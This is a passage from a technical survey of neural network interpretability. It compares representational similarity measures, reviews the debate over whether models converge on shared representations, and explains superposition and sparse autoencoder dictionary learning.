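|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for whether a text answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
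| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged in accuracy on the HANS sentences from 0 to nearly 60 per cent, and all three measures, computed from activations on ordinary sentences, partly tracked these differences. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds, which had looked like a flaw in the earlier test, therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it was never far behind the best measure. But its average over all the language tests was only slightly higher (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA), and none of the measures was much use for antonyms or numbers.

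In 2022, Davari and colleagues found that in many cases they could easily alter representations to change CKA while keeping the network's behaviour much the same. This can happen in the small network, whose output unit adds the two activations. Moving a picture's activations from (1, 0) to (11, −10) leaves the sum at 1. If we do this for the right picture alone, every output stays the same, but this one outlier, in a direction the network doesn't use, lowers the linear CKA with the original from 1 to 0.51. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently, unless someone has checked for outliers.

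### No measure wins throughout

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald et al., 2024) is a much larger comparison, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests take networks trained from different seeds and compare their similarity scores with their differences in accuracy or individual predictions. Three others use groups of networks trained differently: with more or fewer random labels, with artificial cues that reveal the correct label to different degrees, or with different amounts of altered training data. A measure passes these three if it rates networks within a group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether a measure rates layers of one network as less similar the further apart they are.

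No measure did best throughout. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for images, where researchers rarely use it. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

Results for individual networks varied even more. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00 between similarity and distance in depth, but the correlation was only 0.11 for ResNet18, a convolutional network. CKA perfectly separated ResNet18 networks that had learned to rely on different cues (a score of 1.00), but scored 0.38 for BERT, where Jaccard similarity scored 0.64. For BERT models that differed only in random seed, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in their predictions and −0.06 with differences in their accuracy.

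How the data is prepared can matter as much as the formula. Two of the 24 measures are versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both representations to the same size. The version with scaling scored 0.49 at separating BERT models trained on different shares of random labels, while the version without it scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations apparently carried information about how much a model had memorized.

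All of these tests have debatable assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside, and they used only the last hidden layer except in the test of layer order. The benchmark is still good evidence against relying on any single measure, because even a measure general enough to compare any two layers can be much better at detecting some differences than others.

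### The number of inputs

Similarity scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared vision models on samples of different sizes. Most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, but one with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000. A narrow kernel depends on fine details of which images lie close together, so individual images affect the score more.

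CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs and many units. In a very wide layer, random activation vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other. The tables of dot products for two unrelated networks then look almost the same, so CKA approaches 1. Murphy and colleagues described this bias in 2024 for brain recordings, which typically cover few stimuli. A debiased version of CKA reduces the problem by leaving out each input's similarity to itself. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes this version in small batches, so that the activations for a whole dataset don't have to fit in memory. Even after this correction, a score has to be compared with a null baseline to tell whether it is high.

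### Geometry-aware measures

*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) questions whether similarity measures should compare the positions of inputs in activation space. It uses the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the surface are identical, but Procrustes and CKA would show a large difference because rolling brings distant parts of the sheet close together.

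Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares how two networks stretch the space of inputs around each point. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the activations change as the input changes. Then G = JᵀJ determines the lengths and angles of small steps after the network has transformed them. For two networks with matrices G and G′, the method solves Gv = λG′v and computes

1 − √(λ_min / λ_max),

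which it averages over the inputs. The result is 0 if one network stretches every direction by the same multiple of what the other does. If A and C accepted every point in a plane instead of four pictures, their distance would be 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9, while A and B would be at distance 0.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on small networks that classified points in a square. Networks that start with small weights tend to learn features of the data, while those that start with large weights stay close to their random starting point. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes, but under MSA they were less similar than networks of the same kind with different seeds.

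However, MSA requires access to the network itself, not just recorded activations, and a well-understood input space with few dimensions. For images, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest studying low-dimensional slices, such as blends of a few examples. The corresponding space for ordinary text is less clear, so MSA is not yet a replacement for CKA in comparing language models.

### Similar readouts from differently organized units

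*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) argues that RSA, CKA and Procrustes compare what someone could read from whole layers, so two layers can match even if their individual units respond to different things.

The experiment used small convolutional networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. For half of them, an extra term in the training objective pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike, so that the units formed groups of digit specialists. All the networks were about 98.5 per cent accurate. The table compares each set of networks (20 seeds per set) with an ordinary network.

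| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organization of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure was the only one that detected the specialists. It treats each unit as a point, instead of the usual choice of each input, and uses the unit's responses to the inputs as coordinates. It then compares the shapes of the two clouds of units using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which doesn't require knowing which unit corresponds to which.

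This result follows partly from how the standard measures work. Any measure that ignores rotations must give A and B a perfect score, even though their units respond to different pictures. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work, including Harvey and colleagues', had already shown that these measures concern linear readouts. Their experiment also shows that ordinary training, at least with one extra term in the objective, can produce networks with nearly the same scores but very different units.

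The consequences for behaviour are less certain. Networks with specialists were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2 per cent against 31.8), but the difference was significant only when averaged over several levels of blur. The extra term also made individual units more selective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grouping them. How much the organization of units matters also depends on whether the layer has a privileged basis. A residual stream has none, so a difference in units alone may be meaningless there.

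Bertram and colleagues also found that a small part of a layer can score close to the maximum when compared with the whole layer. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons was enough. RSA and CKA stayed near the maximum even for neurons chosen at random. This helps researchers who can record only a few units, but it also means that a high score may reveal little about the other 95 per cent. Bertram and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of what can be read from the layer together with a measure of how its units are organized.

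Even such a pair of scores would not describe what either layer represents, which has to be found out separately. Every measure here uses only numbers computed from two networks, not the meaning of the inputs. If four sentences produced the same activations as the four pictures, the table's scores for A, B and C would not change.

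## Comparisons of trained networks: do their representations converge?

If capable networks encode the same inputs in much the same way, researchers could describe one network carefully and reuse most of the description for others, instead of starting again with each new model. Much of the recent debate over whether networks do this concerns a 2024 proposal.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

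In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects.

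Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and dataset. They grouped the models by how many visual tasks each could solve, then used mutual nearest neighbours to measure how similar the representations were within each group. The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models. Because the two can't receive the same inputs, Huh and colleagues used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest images in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model that learns from captions, matched the language models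 best, and further training it on image classification weakened the match.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to recognize "right or top" in the four-pixel pictures can give the right and top pictures the same activations. If it must also recognize "right or bottom", it has to keep all four pictures apart. Another possible cause is capacity. Two small networks may be unable to represent the best solution and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it.

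The argument from tasks is a better explanation of shared information than of shared distances. Networks A, B and C can all solve both tasks, although the distances in C differ from those in A.

### How width and depth raise the scores

Larger models can also appear more similar for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two: layer width and the number of layers.

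When there are few inputs, width biases CKA upward. Suppose two layers each have d units whose activations on n inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1. The true covariances between the layers are all zero, but each of the d² covariances estimated from the inputs has an expected square of 1/(n − 1), so their squares add up to about d²/(n − 1). Linear CKA divides this sum by a quantity close to d when n is much larger than d, so two unrelated layers score roughly d/n.

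For wider layers the denominator grows too, and the score is closer to d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Real activations usually vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline but doesn't remove it.

Width also inflates the scores of representations that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, and prove that with a fixed number of inputs the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

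Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond. They often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers to search, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Even if all the layers are unrelated, a larger search tends to find a higher maximum. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

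μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. The second term is about 25 per cent larger for the 48-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the number of separate comparisons is effectively smaller, but it still grows with depth.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. If two representations of n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.0098.

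### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline directly, using the activations they want to compare. For one pair of layers, the procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the similarity score s with the inputs in the same order in both representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, which pairs each image with a random caption, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
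3. Sort the original score together with the K shuffled ones, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Compute the calibrated score

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0),

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1. Scores at or below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score remains 1. If the representations are unrelated, the original order is no more likely to give a high score than a shuffled one, so the calibrated score is above 0 at most 5 per cent of the time.

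If the reported score is a maximum over pairs of layers, the calibration has to repeat the whole search. Each round applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the highest. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would remove only part of the inflation.

The procedure works for any similarity measure and takes little compute for most of them. Shuffling doesn't change the similarities between inputs within a network, so the program only has to relabel them. On one graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for mutual nearest neighbours.

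### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues used this procedure to repeat the comparison of vision and language models, with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Pairs of models | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
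|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation fell sharply for measures that compare all distances or dot products, but hardly changed for nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. Videos and their descriptions gave a similar result, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend in nearest neighbours.

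Calibration weakened the trend with capability, but all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance under both kinds of measure. The claim that the trend disappears is too strong for linear CKA, where the correlation was 0.45.

The exact figures also depend on the models. The RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on the smaller set of 48 pairs. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so much of the drop in its score probably comes from calibrating the search over layers.

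Gröger and colleagues note that there is no true scale of similarity to check the scores against, so they report whether evidence of convergence remains after calibration and don't claim to prove convergence. Their statistical guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to preserve those groups. They leave open why neighbourhoods should converge when the overall geometry does not.

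They also conclude that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel fell to about zero after calibration. But with such a narrow kernel, almost every input counts as similar only to itself, so the raw scores are close to 1 for almost any two representations and the test can detect little.

### Shared relations or shared distances

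*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of distance more directly. The paper notes that mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that compares only which inputs are close, while CKA is a global measure that compares numerical similarities. Either the difference in scale or the difference in what is compared could explain why one trend survived calibration better than the other.

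To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each representation they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links the two trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with model size after calibration and correlated at 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours.

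They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log D − log D′| / t),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost zero for t = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained.

| Tolerance t | Nearest neighbours | Tree links |
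|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance has to lower the scores, so these falls are not surprising by themselves. The trend with model size also flattened for both neighbours and links, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

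The evidence about distances is more convincing than the evidence about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join an input to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore largely measures local structure, which probably explains much of the 0.968 correlation. You et al. say that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

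These results suggest basing a general description on which inputs a network represents as similar. A claim that one pair of inputs is twice as far apart as another is less likely to hold in another network.

### Coarse agreement in larger datasets

Agreement on neighbours may itself be limited to broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 captioned images. The models shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours on average, with a mutual nearest neighbour score of 0.135, though this is well above the chance level of 0.0098.

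With so few images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be other vehicles. In a much larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's may be captions about the same model of car. Both sets are sensible, but they no longer match. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million images, the score fell to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

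*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this fall to scale. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed shrinks each neighbourhood, which makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues found the same dependence, since agreement stayed stable when k was always 1 per cent of the dataset. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the dataset grew, even with k fixed. This suggests that image and text models do differ in how they arrange similar inputs.

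Other results also weakened the case for convergence. Similarity rose with language ability but levelled off for recent models, and allowing several captions per image or several images per caption reduced agreement. Stronger language models and more detailed captions didn't produce agreement within categories.

Koepke and colleagues also question the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the ten nearest of 1,024 inputs are still a broad neighbourhood. Their results support describing both image and text models by categories such as "car", but support finer distinctions less well.

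The measured agreement between networks also depends on which individual inputs are chosen. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree on each image and shows that selecting images by this measure changes the agreement between vision and language models.

### Linear structure as an explanation

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why neighbours might agree when distances do not. They suppose that each input X has a few attributes, and that a network represents the input as a sum of directions, one per attribute:

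f(X) = V(z ⊙ m) + noise.

The vector z has a 1 for each attribute the input has and a 0 for every other attribute, and it is the same for every network. The strengths m, the matrix of directions V and the noise can differ between networks. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, two inputs that share enough attributes will be close in every network. Their exact distance also depends on the strengths, which vary between networks, so the model predicts that networks will agree on which inputs are close but not on how far apart they are.

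Bangachev and colleagues tested each part of this model on 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. Sparse autoencoder features usually agreed better across models than the original activations did, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling the vectors to the same length also improved agreement for every pair.

One test of the role of noise compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common and rare English words. Agreement was higher for common words, and the drop for rarer words roughly tracked 1/√frequency, as sampling error would. The pattern remained within single-token words and within a single part of speech. A description that transfers well for common inputs may therefore transfer less well for rare ones.

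They disagree with Gröger and colleagues about why wider models score higher. They argue that random numbers are a poor model of real activations because real activations are so structured. A wider layer has room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, which would reduce interference and make representations genuinely more similar. In their experiments, the directions learned by the autoencoders got closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the raw activation vectors did not.

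This objection affects the theory more than the calibration, which shuffles real activations and doesn't assume they are random. In a separate test on vision models with a fixed number of images, Gröger and colleagues found that the threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). Width may have both effects. Bangachev and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well their explanation applies to the largest language models.

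### The supposed endpoint

Convergence to a shared model of reality is a stronger claim than convergence between networks. One endpoint that Huh and colleagues propose is a table of pointwise mutual information, which records how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects this interpretation. It argues that such a table is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The argument for a common table also assumes that every sensor records events without losing information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors do lose information, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

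Bangachev and colleagues add the practical objection that an activation vector has at most a few thousand coordinates, while the table would cover billions of items. Dot products between activations could match the table only if it had a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations.

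These objections are serious for the philosophical claim but matter less for describing activations, because researchers can transfer a description between two networks whose representations match, whether or not those representations match reality.

### Translating between networks

Researchers can also test convergence by using one network's activations in another. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision model to the last layers of another through a trained linear layer, a technique called stitching. Huh and colleagues report that a model trained to recognize objects could be joined to one trained to recognize scenes and still perform well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined model could caption images and answer questions about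 them.

Successful stitching shows that one network can use the other's information after a suitable map. This is a weaker condition than having the same geometry. For example, a linear layer could stitch C perfectly to A's output unit, even though the linear CKA between A and C is only 0.71.

Relative representations can connect two networks without training a layer between them. Moschella and colleagues introduced this anchor method in 2022 and used it to connect an encoder trained on one language, such as English, to a decoder trained on another, such as French. It was later used to transfer probes between Llama and Mistral. The method still requires corresponding anchors in the two networks.

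In 2025, Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between two models' embeddings without any matching examples. It uses cycle consistency, the requirement that translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.

Cycle consistency alone can't identify the correct translation. The activations of A and its rotated copy B both form squares. Eight rotations and reflections map one square onto the other, and each can be reversed exactly, but only one matches each picture with itself. Translation without examples therefore works only if the data's shape is irregular enough to rule out wrong matches and both networks preserve that shape. Successful translation without examples is stronger evidence of shared geometry than successful stitching.

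Koepke and colleagues object that tests of alignment without joint training, including tests of unpaired matching, used restricted settings. They cite, for example, a method for matching images and text that its developers tested on two datasets with 100 classes each. They argue that such results don't extend to large, realistic collections of images and text. The objection is weaker for translation between two text models, because in their own experiments agreement between models of the same kind persisted as the data grew.

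### Shared weight statistics

Networks may also have similar activations because training gives them similar weights. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) examined this in VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers. Each filter in these networks has a small grid of weights for each input channel. A channel is the map of activations that one filter produces across the image.

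They first looked for the patterns that explained most of the variation among these grids. The same few patterns appeared in every layer from the second onwards. These patterns also appeared with grids of different sizes, with three image datasets, and even when the training images had random labels.

Guth and Ménard then fixed these patterns and trained only the weights that combine channels. To compare two networks, they aligned their activations with the best Procrustes rotation Q. If Q turns the first network's activations into the second's, a unit with weights w in the next layer of the first network corresponds to a unit with weights Qw in the second. They then compared the covariances of the corrected weights on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation and 1 is the similarity expected from a new sample of weights with the same covariance.

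Networks trained on different image datasets had similar covariances over a range of layers, though less so towards the output. Networks trained on different sets of random labels were also similar up to the fifth layer. But a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, even though they had seen the same images. The task therefore seems to have little effect on the spatial patterns but a large effect on how the network combines channels.

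These comparisons used small images and a single family of networks. They also matched the overall distribution of weights rather than individual units, so they are compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that only 1 to 4 per cent of units in language models have close counterparts in networks trained from other seeds.

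## Dictionary learning: splitting activations into sparse features

Units may have so few close counterparts in other networks because networks encode properties of their inputs as directions that don't line up with units. Two networks could then encode the same properties without having any units in common. Dictionary learning tries to find these directions from the activations alone, so, unlike in probing, nobody has to choose the properties in advance.

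### More features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave an influential explanation of why units make a poor vocabulary. A layer of d units has room for only d perpendicular directions, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use this extra room to store more features than they have units, an arrangement they call superposition. Some features then have to share units whatever axes we choose, unlike the features in network B, which a rotation separates.

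To demonstrate superposition, they trained a small network to compress five feature values into two numbers and rebuild all five. If z is the list of values and the columns of W are the features' directions, the network's output is

ReLU(WᵀWz + b).

The training error weighted some of the five features more heavily than others. When most features were active at once, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

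It is harder to establish that language models do the same, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear which of their findings from toy networks apply to them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for compound words in the activations of Pythia language models. Single units responded to a compound but also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three units identified one compound almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the study did not show that the features outnumber the units.

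### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind dictionary learning is that activations are sums of feature directions:

f(x) = Az(x).

Here f(x) is the activation vector for input x, z(x) is a list of M feature values, and each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. M can be much larger than the number of units, but only a few entries of z(x), at most K, are nonzero for any one input. For a headline about a Wimbledon final, the nonzero entries might stand for tennis, the two players and England.

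Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a feature. In network A, "the right pixel is lit" has a direction, but "the lit pixel is on the horizontal axis" does not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of a feature and the evaluation data.

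Sparsity makes the equation informative. Without it, any invertible matrix G gives another decomposition, f(x) = (AG)(G⁻¹z(x)), and we'd have no reason to prefer either. Requiring sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because G⁻¹z(x) usually has many nonzero entries even when z(x) has few.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a precise version of this argument. It assumes that the equation holds exactly, that the directions are distinct enough for z(x) to be recoverable from f(x), and that the inputs include every combination of K features in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary of the same size needs more than K active features for some inputs, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs.

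Peng and colleagues give the analogy of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, one for the pair and one for the missing pavement. They stress that the theorem does not show that such features exist. Its assumptions are also demanding, since no real collection of text contains every combination of features.

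### Three features in two dimensions

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how sparsity makes it possible to recover features. Suppose a layer of two units stores three nonnegative features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.5.

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negatives with zero gives the correct feature values: 2, 0 and 0. The same decoder works for any input with one active feature.

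If the first two features both have a value of 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. We can correct this by subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and dividing by 1.5, which gives 1, 1 and 0. This second decoder works whenever at least one feature is inactive. If all three have a value of 1, their directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

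A linear decoder does worse. If the features are independent and equally variable, the best linear decoder explains only two thirds of the variation in each feature, no matter how rarely the features are active.

The mathematics of compressed sensing extends this to larger layers. If at most K of M features are active at once, a suitable nonlinear decoder can recover them from a layer whose width is proportional to K log(M/K). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a linear decoder needs a wider layer to read every feature, with a width that grows almost with the square of K. In both cases the width grows only with the logarithm of M, so the number of features can be exponential in the number of units. The linear case may be more relevant to what a network can use, because a layer normally starts by multiplying its input by a matrix.

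### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, both the directions and the feature values are unknown. A sparse autoencoder estimates them together. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder, U and b, turns the activations into one number per feature, and the nonlinearity σ sets most of these to zero. The decoder, D and c, rebuilds the activations as a sum of the columns of D, which have length 1 and serve as the feature directions. The researcher chooses the number of features, which is usually many times the number of units. In the original design, σ is ReLU and training minimizes

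‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, encourages sparsity but also makes the values of active features too small. In the three-feature example, if the first feature has a value of s, the loss for the activation vector (2, 0) is (2 − s)² + λs. This is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the autoencoder sets the feature to 1.8 instead of 2.

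Later designs control sparsity in other ways. The table applies three nonlinearities to the same encoder values, 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and −1.0.

| Design | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replace negative values with zero | 2.0, 1.1, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | Keep the k largest values | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 0.5 | Keep values above the threshold | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0 |

TopK needs no penalty, because k fixes the number of active features. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features rather than how strongly they activate.

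Many features stop activating entirely during training. According to Shi and colleagues, this can happen to 90 per cent of the features in a large TopK dictionary. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, partly by training inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

Rewarding sparsity can also distort the features. Activating one feature for a combination of properties is sparser than activating a separate feature for each, so a general feature may stay inactive where a specific one already covers the case. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because another feature represents snakes. This problem is known as absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce it by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. On Gemma-2-2B,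 this lowered a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but also reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

### Labelling the features

The directions in a trained dictionary have no names. Researchers usually name a feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, and they now leave most of this work to language models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) collected the ten passages on which each feature was most active and marked the tokens that activated it. Claude 4.1 Opus then wrote a short description of the feature.

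To test a description, they showed it to Claude with the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly and ten random ones, and asked which passages matched. Average accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. This is a fairly easy test, because random passages are usually about something else and weaker activations are left out. A description could pass and still be wrong about most of the inputs that activate the feature, which is the same problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT's units.

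Labels can also be too broad. One feature of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the label "OpenAI". Amplifying it made the model generate text identifying itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that the feature has a more specific role.

Chemistry offers a better reference because chemists have already named the parts of a molecule. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. They searched for features that were more active inside a known chemical fragment than elsewhere in the same molecule. One feature responded to the second nitrogen atom of a urea group and another to fluorine attached to an aromatic ring. For the fragments tested, the best features were more specific than the best units or principal components.

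The same molecule can be written as several different strings. In the first layer, switching between these strings left the set of active features almost unchanged, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.97. The overlap was lower in deeper layers, so many of the features there seem to depend on the order in which the string lists the atoms.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, groups led by Bricken and Cunningham separately reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in small language models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Gemma Scope, a public collection from the same year, contains more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

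These sizes do not measure how many features the models encode. The Gemma Scope researchers warned that many learned features probably overlap, and that a dictionary of 30 million would not show that there are 30 million features. The Claude report, reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), says only that superposition has been shown to occur in toy networks in some situations.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built sparsity into the network itself. They replaced each activation vector with the sum of the few most similar vectors, called codes, from a learned list, and fine-tuned the network to work with them. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to predict sequences from a machine with 100 states. Individual codes identified the machine's states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best units. But the codes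 describe the modified network, which performed worse than the original. Only 63.7 per cent of the transitions it produced were valid, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original.

### What a dictionary leaves unexplained

Recent dictionaries still miss a substantial part of the activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken explained 81.7 per cent of the variance in the activations of two 8-billion-parameter language models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) reached about 87 per cent in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, but on two networks with only five layers.

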